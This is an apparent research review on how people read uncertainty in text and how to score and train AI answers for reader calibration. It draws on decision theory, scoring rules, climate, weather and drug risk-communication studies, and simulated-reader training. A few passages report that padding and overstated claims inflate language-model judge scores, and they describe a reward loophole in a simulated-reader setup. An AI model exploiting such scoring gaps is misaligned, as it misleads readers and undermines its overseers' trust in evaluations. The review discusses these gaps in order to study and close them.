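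The value of information is an upper limit on how much people gain from it, and they may gain much less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people can misread AI advice or give it too much or too little weight. It adds that the relevant measure is usually the value of the advice combined with what the person already knows. For example, flagging a claim as uncertain adds very little if every reader already doubts it.

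### Where real readers fall short

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same approach to people who form their own view before they see the AI's. Only cases where the two views disagree matter. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. The baseline is now the better of always following the AI and always following oneself, and the benchmark is choosing the better source in each case.

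Researchers usually count every acceptance of a wrong AI answer as overreliance. Guo and colleagues object that this mixes two problems, since a person may follow the AI too often, or may follow it in the wrong cases. To separate them, they calculate a third score, the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did. Then

reliance loss = (benchmark − third score) / (benchmark − baseline)

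discrimination loss = (third score − participant's score) / (benchmark − baseline).

Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI disagree. The AI is right on 60 and the person on 40, and an ideal reader could always tell which. The baseline is 60 correct answers and the benchmark is 100. The person follows the AI on 70 questions and gets 48 of them right, then keeps her own answer on the other 30 and gets 18 right, for a total of 66. Anyone who followed the AI 70 times would get at most 90, because the AI is right only 60 times and at least 10 of the answers they accepted would be wrong. Her reliance loss is therefore 10/40, or 25%, and her discrimination loss is 24/40, or 60%. Correcting how often she follows the AI would recover at most 10 of the 34 questions she got wrong, even though the 22 wrong answers she accepted may look like overreliance.

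Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation sets a high benchmark because it assumes that an ideal reader could tell from each question who was right, but a more cautious version that grouped similar cases led to the same conclusions. If AI answers in general have this problem, a blanket warning that "AI can make mistakes" would help little, and marks on particular claims could help more.

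Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the framework to evaluate explanations of AI predictions, such as heatmaps highlighting the words that led to a prediction. They start from the result that an ideal reader who has the case and the AI's prediction learns nothing new from an explanation computed from those two. Such an explanation can help real people only by drawing their attention to information they had but failed to use.

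They therefore recommend measuring three things. The theoretic value of an explanation is the most an ideal reader could gain from all the information in the case. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain not already captured by people's unaided decisions. The behavioural value is the difference, in a randomised experiment, between people who get the explanation and people who don't. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they put the theoretic value at about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline. The explanations alone provided much less.

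Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why the extra measures help. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost nothing that unaided readers had missed, so researchers could have predicted the result from a pilot without explanations. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped, so little of the gain can have come from which words were highlighted.

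A hedge or a flag has an advantage over these explanations because it can show how confident the model is in each claim. The plain text of an answer doesn't show this, so even an ideal reader could learn something from the hedge or flag.

### Scoring rules for text

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also note that any payoff can be turned into a proper score. The evaluator asks for a belief, works out the best action for someone who holds it, and awards the payoff of that action. With two actions, the score has one threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper, because beliefs on the same side of the threshold get the same score.

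Wu and Hartline use a score of this type for homework reviews. Their language model classifies each review, point by point, as agreeing, disagreeing or silent. Agreement ("true") counts as a belief of 1 and disagreement ("false") as a belief of 0, and the threshold is the prior. They call the rule V-shaped because an honest writer's expected score is lowest when her belief equals the prior and rises in a straight line on either side. Lu and colleagues give the following version.

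| What the text reports | Prior 0.5, point true | Prior 0.5, point false | Prior 0.2, point true | Prior 0.2, point false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Not stated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the prior is 0.2, a correct "true" earns more than a correct "false" because "false" is easier to guess. A writer who knows nothing beyond the prior has an expected score of 0.5 whatever she writes, so she gains nothing by bluffing. Wu and Hartline prove that this holds even when the language model makes errors. A student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than she would by answering "I don't know", even if she writes text designed to confuse the model. For students who have looked, Lu and colleagues state that reporting honestly is still the best strategy as long as the model reverses the meaning of a report less than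 half the time.

The three-way report cannot represent a hedge, however. The method assumes that a writer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. For the 0.60 claim, with a prior of 0.30, a writer who states it flatly expects a score of 0.71, and one who leaves it out gets 0.50. A system trained on this version of the rule would learn to state the doubtful claim flatly. Reading hedges as probabilities, which Lu and colleagues did not test, would avoid this if the language model interpreted hedges as people do.

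The basic rule also agrees poorly with human graders. Lu and colleagues compared several scores with instructors' marks for student reviews on 22 assignments. A simple average of V-shaped scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the marks. Their own proper rule reached 0.72, and a language model that graded the reviews directly reached 0.55. Their rule had an advantage because it was fitted to the marks, but the comparison shows that a proper rule can be close to human judgement.

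A score can agree well with human ratings and still be easy to game. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring reviews, summaries and answers against reference texts. Language model judges agreed best with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.63 on peer reviews. The researchers then altered the texts without adding information, for example by rewording them or padding them with empty sentences. These changes significantly raised the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. Rewriting every claim in its strongest possible form significantly raised scores in 19 of the 20 tests that used it. Training a model to score well with such a judge would therefore probably train it to sound certain.

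The best alternative the researchers found resisted all 30 manipulations. It splits two reference texts, one from the same task and one from an unrelated task, into single statements. A language model then checks which statements the candidate text supports, and the score is the support for the matching reference minus the support for the unrelated one. Vague or generic content tends to support both, so it cancels out. The score also fell in 34 of 37 tests where the researchers had damaged the text, for instance by deleting every other sentence. A version that compared whole texts also resisted all 30 manipulations but missed 15 of the 37 kinds of damage, so part of its resistance may come from being insensitive to changes in the text.

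The new method agreed less with human ratings than the judges did, with agreement of 0.20 to 0.47 across four datasets. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of manipulations, and a model trained against the score might learn others. They also say that their measures are not proper scoring rules, because they compare one text with another rather than a probability with an outcome. All of these methods score texts, and the closest thing they have to a reader is the language model that extracts the reports. In the V-shaped version, that model's belief about a point can take only three values.

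### When nobody knows the payoffs

One objection to scoring readers' decisions is that an evaluator rarely knows what readers have at stake, and these stakes differ among readers of the same answer. The stakes vary even within one profession. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives the example of doctors, who treat a missed diagnosis as more or less serious depending on the patient's age.

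Some comparisons don't depend on the payoffs. In the essay example, the exact number never leads to a wrong decision. The hedge misleads readers with thresholds between 0.60 and 0.70, and the plain statement misleads those with thresholds between 0.60 and 0.95. So the number is always at least as good as the hedge, and the hedge is always at least as good as the plain statement. Where omission ranks depends on readers' thresholds. It serves them better than the hedge if their thresholds are between 0.60 and 0.70, and worse if they are between 0.30 and 0.60. Statisticians have a similar ranking for signals, the Blackwell order, in which one signal ranks above another only if an ideal user would do at least as well with it in every possible decision. The same paper shows that checking V-shaped rules is enough to establish this order.

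When the ranking depends on payoffs, averaging over plausible thresholds is a reasonable fallback but can hide serious harm to a minority of readers. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove that optimising forecasts for a single score, such as the Brier score, can't protect every user, but that calibrated forecasts ensure nobody who acts on them does noticeably worse in the long run than if they had acted on the overall frequency of the event. Kleinberg and colleagues propose reporting the worst result over all bounded proper scores. An evaluator can estimate this to within a factor of two by checking one threshold at a time and taking the worst result.

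This guarantee is weak because it holds even for a reader who is told only the overall frequency, 0.88, for every claim. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that for questions with four or more possible answers, no simple family of rules generates all the proper scores the way V-shaped rules do for true-or-false claims.

The evaluator may also not know which actions are available to the reader, and this can matter more than not knowing the stakes. Suppose the student can look the claim up, losing 0.15 marks for doing so, and use it only if it proves true. If an error still loses her 2 marks, looking the claim up is her best choice whenever she puts its probability between 0.15 and 0.925. A student who has read the hedge or the exact number will now check the claim and gain 0.45 marks on average (0.60 − 0.15). One who has read the plain statement will still use it unchecked and lose 0.2 on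 average. The hedge is now as good as the exact number, though it was as harmful as the plain statement when she couldn't check. Omitting the claim would do equally well if she thought to look it up, but she may not think of a claim she hasn't seen. A test that offers only "use it" or "leave it out" will therefore undervalue hedges for anyone who can easily check.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't act consistently on the beliefs they report. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. No single probability threshold explained their predictions. When Guo and colleagues put both tasks on the same payoff scale, participants did better with probabilities than with decisions. A reader score based on beliefs alone would have overstated how well those people decided.

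## Risk communication studies that tested audiences

Climate scientists, weather forecasters and doctors regularly have to explain uncertainty to the public, and some researchers have tested how people respond. They gave participants a message and recorded what the participants thought it meant, what they now believed, what they chose to do, or how far they trusted the source. Changing the message often improved one of these outcomes without affecting the others.

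### What people take probability words to mean

In the simplest studies, people put a percentage on a word such as "likely". Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions. Most of the respondents were students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average varied only modestly from study to study. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95% and "never" 1%. Adding "very" moved the percentage about halfway to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found that doctors, medical students and other health professionals gave almost the same median values to 12 expressions.

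Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that 19 language models interpret probability words much as the average person does. But Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as having distinctly different meanings for different people, and Petridis and colleagues report that some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. To score faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues used a table that converts "possible" to a probability between 0.4 and 0.55. An answer could therefore get full marks for using "possible" even though many readers take it to mean "hardly any chance".

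How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research showing that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common, and also when it is severe. For example, "possible" deafness seems more likely than "possible" insomnia even if the two are equally common. This is partly because people soften bad news out of tact, and listeners know this and make a correction that a fixed table of words and numbers cannot capture.

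### Climate reports with and without numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words official meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers pick up these meanings. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended, and also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit.

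One group saw only the sentences, another could click a button to open the panel's conversion table, and two more saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
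| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, readers took the extreme phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of readings outside the official range from 53% to 41%, but many people still gave an estimate that contradicted the range in front of them.

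The conversion table helped much less. Of the ranges people gave for the four main phrases, 6% fell entirely within the official range for that phrase among those who saw only the sentences, compared with 13.5% among those who could look up the meanings. A help page defining "probably" as a chatbot uses it would presumably help no more than the table did.

Misreading raises the expected Brier score more at the low end of the probability scale. Suppose a "very unlikely" event has a 5% chance and readers adopt the probability they think the phrase means. A reader who believes 33% adds 0.078 to the expected score, and one who believes 17% adds 0.014. For a "very likely" event with a 95% chance, the misreading adds 0.008 when the phrase appears without numbers and 0.0025 when it appears with them.

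The wording of the sentences may explain some of the trouble with "very unlikely". Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of them to get enough negative phrases, which produced double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain would not keep becoming more frequent. Outside such sentences, negative words tend to be stronger than positive ones. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that "unlikely" was further from 50% than "likely".

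*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger test that supports the general result. It covered 25 samples of the public, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences that expressed uncertainty in either words alone or words and numbers. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Adding numbers brought the readings closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages. According to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the phrases as intended with words alone and 40% did with numbers.

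Another remedy is to change what the words officially mean. Budescu and other colleagues set new boundaries for the four phrases, based on the everyday meanings American participants gave them. About 40% of the earlier British and Australian readings fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's own. A writer who followed the new boundaries would therefore have been misread less often, without any change in how readers understood the phrases. An AI system could similarly choose the hedge whose usual reading matches the model's confidence.

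These results all concern comprehension. Participants used the slider to show what they thought the authors meant, and someone can understand "very likely" and still think the panel is wrong.

### Decisions about icy roads and late buses

Weather researchers have gone further and scored the decisions people make with a forecast. Joslyn and LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, give their main conclusion in the title of their 2012 paper, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three experiments of this kind in detail.

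Each student played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 virtual nights, they saw a forecast and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. The students learned the actual temperature after each decision, and those who finished with enough virtual money got a few real dollars.

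In the first experiment, everyone saw the expected temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage ("20% chance"), and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth saw a decision aid's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. Forecast errors were small on half of the nights and twice as large on the rest.

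LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so luck didn't affect the scores. The table covers the 150 participants who started with the more accurate forecasts. The last two columns are for nights close to the threshold.

| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Trust (1 to 5) | Failed to salt at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 51% | 30% |
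| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% | 22% |
| With percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 65% | 10% |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 54% | 21% |

Each way of giving the chance of freezing removed about a third of the loss. Yet people who saw percentages were the most likely to leave the roads unsalted when the chance was just above 17%, the threshold at which salting becomes the less expensive choice on average. The two results are compatible because mistakes near the threshold cost little. Leaving the roads unsalted costs an average of $1,200 at a 20% chance of freezing, only $200 more than salting, and $2,400 at a 40% chance, which is $1,400 more.

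The participants seem to have understood the percentages but applied the wrong threshold. Among the few who described a cut-off when asked about their strategy, the average cut-off was 31% for people who saw percentages and 27 days in 100 for people who saw frequencies. Only two of the 155 people in those groups mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. A comprehension test would not have revealed this problem, because someone who salts only above 31% can still explain what "20% chance" means.

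Anyone who followed the decision aid's advice every night would have made the best possible choices, but the advice group didn't do significantly better than people who saw only a temperature. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the advice to some participants, either with the arithmetic or by describing its long-run benefits. Neither explanation improved trust or the average value of decisions, although people with advice did make somewhat fewer errors near the threshold. In a third experiment, people given both advice and a probability did better than the temperature-only group, but *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reports that the combination was no better than the probability alone. An AI answer that just tells people to "verify this information" might have similarly little effect.

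The benefit of probabilities also depended on what people had seen first. For the 134 participants who started with the less accurate forecasts, the format made no significant difference. On those nights, people shown percentages lost an average of $452, and people shown only a temperature lost $453. These 134 participants also did worse later with the more accurate forecasts than people who had started with them. If chatbot users behave similarly, good uncertainty estimates may help least after a run of bad answers.

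LeClerc's participants were nearly all undergraduates, but Joslyn (2021) summarises later work in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* and concludes that the benefits of numbers don't depend on higher education.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, used a similar design to compare ways of showing the same probabilities. People decided when to leave for a bus, with money at stake. Some saw only a single predicted arrival time, while others also saw the uncertainty, as text or as a graph. The best display showed 50 equally likely arrival times as dots, so people could count the dots to see how often they would miss the bus. People who saw it earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only the single time.

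Text did worse than the dots, and how much it helped depended on which probability it reported. A sentence can usually give only one or two points from a range of possibilities. Saying that the bus has an 85% chance of arriving after 8:05 helps someone who can accept missing one bus in seven, but it is little use to someone with a flight to catch. This is the problem of unknown payoffs again, and it applies to AI answers because they consist mostly of sentences.

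### Understanding a drug and choosing one

A drug advertisement can be true and still tell people little about the drug's benefit. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) quotes an advertisement saying that Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk did fall, from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years, but the advertisement left out those two numbers. Research has repeatedly found that patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative reduction in risk. In an earlier analysis of magazine advertisements, only 13% gave any data on benefit.

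Schwartz and Woloshin designed a one-page alternative, the drug facts box. Its main part is a table showing how often each good or bad outcome happened to people who took the drug and to people who didn't. They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested it in two national randomised trials, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

The first trial compared two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly better. One group of 109 people saw an advertisement and a box for each drug, and another group of 122 saw the advertisements with the standard list of risks and side effects. In the box group, 70% correctly said that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the other group. In the second trial, people judged how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Of those who saw the box, 72% answered correctly, compared with 9% of those who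 didn't, 65% of whom overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

The box raised the share of correct answers by 62 percentage points, but the share of people choosing the better heartburn drug by only about 38. In the box group, 68% said they would take the better drug, compared with about 30% of the control group, according to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*. Some people in the control group evidently chose well without knowing how much better the drug was.

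These trials can't show whether the table itself helped, because the control groups never saw the benefit data. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave everyone the same facts. They recruited 2,305 people matched to the UK population and assigned each to read about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines for older people, in either a table or prose. Participants then answered 12 questions with the summary still on the screen. One question was how many of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum.

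People who read the table scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on understanding than people who read the prose. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen table reader would score higher than a randomly chosen prose reader about 61% of the time. Six weeks later, the difference in what people remembered had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations.

Readers also found the table more engaging, but they trusted it no more than the prose and didn't feel better informed, although they were. A survey that asked only whether people felt they understood their options would therefore have found no difference between the formats. Treatment decisions didn't change either. Brick and colleagues had predicted this because they had chosen to study treatments with no clearly best option. Better comprehension can't improve decisions when every option is reasonable, so the result doesn't conflict with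 the heartburn trial.

### Accurate error bars, inaccurate beliefs

People can understand a message about uncertainty and still draw the wrong conclusion because it describes a different uncertainty from the one that concerns them. For example, scientific graphs often show an average with a bar around it. The bar may be a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average, or a prediction interval, which shows how much individual results vary. In a group of 100 people, the confidence interval is about a tenth as wide as the prediction interval.

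*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared confidence intervals with prediction intervals in a game about sliding boulders across ice. Participants saw how far an ordinary boulder and a special one tend to slide, then said what they would pay to use the special one in a contest. People who saw confidence intervals offered more than people who saw prediction intervals, and they overestimated how much the special boulder would help. In a second experiment, prediction intervals, or animations showing one possible result after another, reduced the error more than rescaling the axis did.

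Both graphs were accurate, but the narrow bars apparently led people to think that the special boulder would beat the ordinary one on nearly every slide. A sentence can probably mislead readers in the same way. If a chatbot says it is "95% certain that this drug lowers blood pressure", some readers will conclude that the drug works for 95% of patients.

### Trust and preference as poor substitutes

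In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as organisations often fear. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the true figure might be different. People who saw the statement recognised that the figure was uncertain. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words instead of a numerical range.

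In the road-salting game, trust went up when forecasts included probabilities. The difference may come from feedback: LeClerc's participants saw how each night turned out, while someone who reads one statistic on a news site never finds out how far off it was. If the roads freeze, a forecast of 35°F looks plainly wrong, but "35°F, with a 20% chance of freezing" does not.

Neither result makes trust a good measure of an uncertainty message. Trust helps people only if it matches how reliable the information is. It did to some extent in the game, where participants gave the less accurate forecasts lower ratings. But trust can also be badly misplaced. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises a national trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, who found that a substantial share of Americans wrongly believe that the Food and Drug Administration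 approves only extremely effective drugs. Lowering those people's trust in drug approval would have been an improvement. In the trial, short explanations of what remained uncertain about a drug led to better choices, and they worked as well without a recommendation as with one.

People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to how well they understand a message. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers generally prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, so a message's writer and reader may favour different versions. Brick and colleagues' readers liked the format that helped them, but they didn't feel better informed by it. Many ratings of AI answers come from people choosing which of two they prefer. If those raters are like Brick and colleagues' participants, their ratings could fail to reflect a large difference in understanding.

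### Applying these methods to AI answers

The research supports putting numbers next to words, preferably in the sentence itself. It also suggests the form of the number matters. Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners treat round numbers as approximate and others as exact, so "62%" conveys more precision than "about 60%". Printing "62%" after a few rounds of resampling therefore implies more precision than the estimate has.

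In Budescu and colleagues' Illinois experiment, some participants saw the IPCC's wide ranges and others saw narrower ones, such as a 10-point range for "likely". People who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower estimates. Their highest and lowest values for "likely" were typically 19 percentage points apart, compared with 32 for people who saw the wide ranges. Readers can evidently take in how precise an estimate is as well as how high, so an AI system could use the width of a range to show how precise its confidence estimate is.

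Recent work has begun to apply these ideas to AI text, though often without testing readers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine language models, most of them small, put statistical predictions into words. Each model received 100 simulated probabilities for an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

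The models usually gave the same answer when asked again, but their phrases didn't reliably track the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't fix this, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. Changing only the subject could also change how well they did. A patient may read "unlikely" differently for cancer than for a restaurant recommendation, and a model may also be inconsistent across subjects.

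Their calibration score checks only whether higher probabilities get stronger phrases. It doesn't measure how readers interpret those phrases, which requires asking them. A model that used "likely" only for probabilities above 80% could score well, even though half of the Illinois readers who saw no numbers took the word to mean 67% or less.

Nearly all of these trials also assumed a source that could accurately judge its own uncertainty, which AI answers lack. LeClerc generated the temperatures from the stated probabilities, so freezing occurred about as often as the forecasts implied. Schwartz and Woloshin took their data from government reviews of clinical trials and wrote a handbook on how to fill in a box. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. A number makes a message clearer even if the number is wrong. In the ten-claim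 example, readers who accepted an overconfident 60% did worse than readers who never saw the claim.

The kind of uncertainty also differs. A frost forecast concerns a future event, and people have years of experience with such forecasts. Where Scipio died is already fixed, so "60% likely" that he died in Rome describes the model's uncertainty about a past event. The statistics used by Van der Bles and colleagues are the closest match because they also concerned facts that were fixed but imperfectly known. But those experiments measured perceived uncertainty and trust, so they don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

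Participants in these trials were also unlikely to miss the message. Budescu and colleagues highlighted the probability word in every sentence and asked about it immediately. In a long chatbot answer, the one hedge that matters may be in a paragraph that the user skims.

The scale of testing is the hardest part of these studies to transfer to chatbots. The IPCC researchers tested 13 sentences and then 8, Brick and colleagues tested two topics, and each team could refine its materials before the main study. A chatbot writes a new text for every user, so no one can test each message before it goes out. Researchers can test a format, such as a range in brackets after each doubtful claim, on a sample of answers, but they then have to assume that it works as well on the rest, including answers where the model's confidence is wrong.

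## Training answers against a simulated reader

Developers can also use a reader score as a reward during training, so that a model learns to write answers that leave readers with accurate beliefs. Human readers are too slow and expensive for this. Band and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024, and their model wrote 768,000 paragraphs in training (1,500 rounds of 512). Paying crowdworkers to read them would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the researchers used a language model as the reader and had people check the result at the end.

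### Calibrated answers and calibrated forecasts

Band and colleagues define a model's answers as calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts she makes from them are calibrated. The strictest version applies to the whole forecast. Across all the clinical notes that lead a doctor to give condition A a 20% chance and condition B an 80% chance, A should be the diagnosis in 20% of cases and B in 80%. The weaker version, which the researchers measured, applies only to the answer the reader thinks most likely. When she gives that answer an 80% chance, it should be right 80% of the time, however she divides the other 20%.

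Both versions guarantee that a reader can rely on her own confidence in certain decisions. Suppose she can either answer a question or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. If her confidence in her favourite answers is calibrated, she can use it to decide whether to answer, because no other cut-off would serve her better on average. She can also work out her average loss in advance. A decision that depends on the runner-up, such as whether to test for the less likely condition as well, needs the stricter version. The guarantee is only relative to other ways of using the same forecasts, so it also covers a reader whose forecasts are calibrated but too vague to be much use.

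### Getting the model to state its confidence

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and first taught it to state its confidence. They took 10,000 trivia questions, had another model turn each one into a request for a paragraph, and sampled eight paragraphs per request from Llama. Claude 2, a larger model, then merged the eight into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. For example, a book title that appears in six of them gets about 75%. Finally, the researchers trained Llama on the merged paragraphs so that it could write this kind of paragraph in one attempt, without Claude 2.

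This is the resampling estimate of confidence again, and it has the same weakness, since it treats a mistake that appears in all eight paragraphs as certain. The second stage can correct this by comparing the stated confidence with the truth.

### The simulated reader and the reward

In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph and a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward is the log of the probability the forecast assigns to the correct answer (the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better).

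Using Claude 2 for all this reading was too expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question. The other assigns a probability to each listed answer, and unlisted answers get zero.

Because the second model handles each answer separately, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and this leaves a loophole. Suppose the answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A paragraph that conveys exactly this earns −0.67 on average. A paragraph that somehow led the reader to give both answers 100% would earn a perfect 0. The reward therefore includes a penalty:

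reward = ln(probability given to the correct answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|.

With λ at 0.5, the paragraph with two certainties would score −0.5 and still beat the honest one. The researchers prove that any λ above 1 prevents this, and they used 5. They also treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so a paragraph that never mentions the right answer loses 9.2 instead of an infinite amount.

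In one example, the question is what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, and the correct answer is the silencer. A version of Llama trained only for factual accuracy credited him with the Maxim machine gun, without hedging. The calibrated model gave 50% to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. Its top answer was also wrong, but its paragraph would lose only 1.4, compared with 9.2 for the unhedged answer. Hedging does slightly worse when the model is right. For a question about *Treasure Island*, the calibrated model gave the correct title 75% and would lose 0.29, while stating the title without hedging would lose nothing.

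The last part of the reward is a penalty that grows as the model's paragraphs become less probable under the first-stage model, which limits how far the model can drift. The simulated reader makes mistakes, so without this penalty the model could settle on odd wording that scores well but means little to a person.

The training task is easier than the definition suggests. Under the definition, the reader may later face any question that the text bears on, but in training the request nearly reveals the question. For example, it may ask for a paragraph on the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship. The reward depends only on that question, so nothing directly checks the confidence of the paragraph's other claims.

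### Results with simulated readers

Band and colleagues tested the model on new trivia questions and on subjects it had not seen in training, with Claude 2 as the reader. Each cell shows how often the reader's top answer was right, followed by the reader's ECE.

| Test | Trained for factuality | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, also used in training) | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
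| Jeopardy (trivia) | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies (claim by claim) | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The comparison with the factuality model overstates the improvement, because the researchers assumed that readers completely believe a text without confidence statements. The ECE in that column is therefore the share of wrong answers. A reader who gave every answer a 63% chance of being correct, which is the model's average accuracy on TriviaQA, would have an ECE near zero.

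The comparison between the two stages is fairer, because both models state their confidence. Training against the simulated reader lowered the ECE by 0.035 to 0.100 in all five tests, and accuracy rose slightly each time. These results are the best evidence that the reward itself works.

The benefit shrank on harder subjects. On biomedical questions, the ECE was 0.342, which means readers were still far too confident. If all of the error was overconfidence, they gave the answer they thought most likely an average probability of about 73% and were right 39% of the time.

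When the researchers showed GPT-4, a much more knowledgeable model, eight examples of merged paragraphs, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.119, close to the small model's 0.108. But GPT-4's readers were right 80% of the time and the small model's 65%, so nearly anyone would be better off with GPT-4. A Brier score would probably have shown the difference, but the researchers reported only accuracy and ECE.

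In the biography test, Claude 2 split each of 500 biographies into claims. It then gave each claim a probability based on its wording, using a conversion table for words such as "likely", so the test doesn't really use a reader. That table puts "possible" at 30%, while the one that Eikema and colleagues used for faithfulness starts at 40%. Unlike the other tests, the biography test covers every claim in the text.

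### The check with people

Band and colleagues then had crowdworkers read paragraphs from three of the models for 1,008 trivia questions. The ECE was 0.116 for the fully trained model, 0.163 for the first-stage model and 0.404 for the factuality model. These figures are close to the simulated ones, and the models rank in the same order, although the margins of error for the first two overlap slightly.

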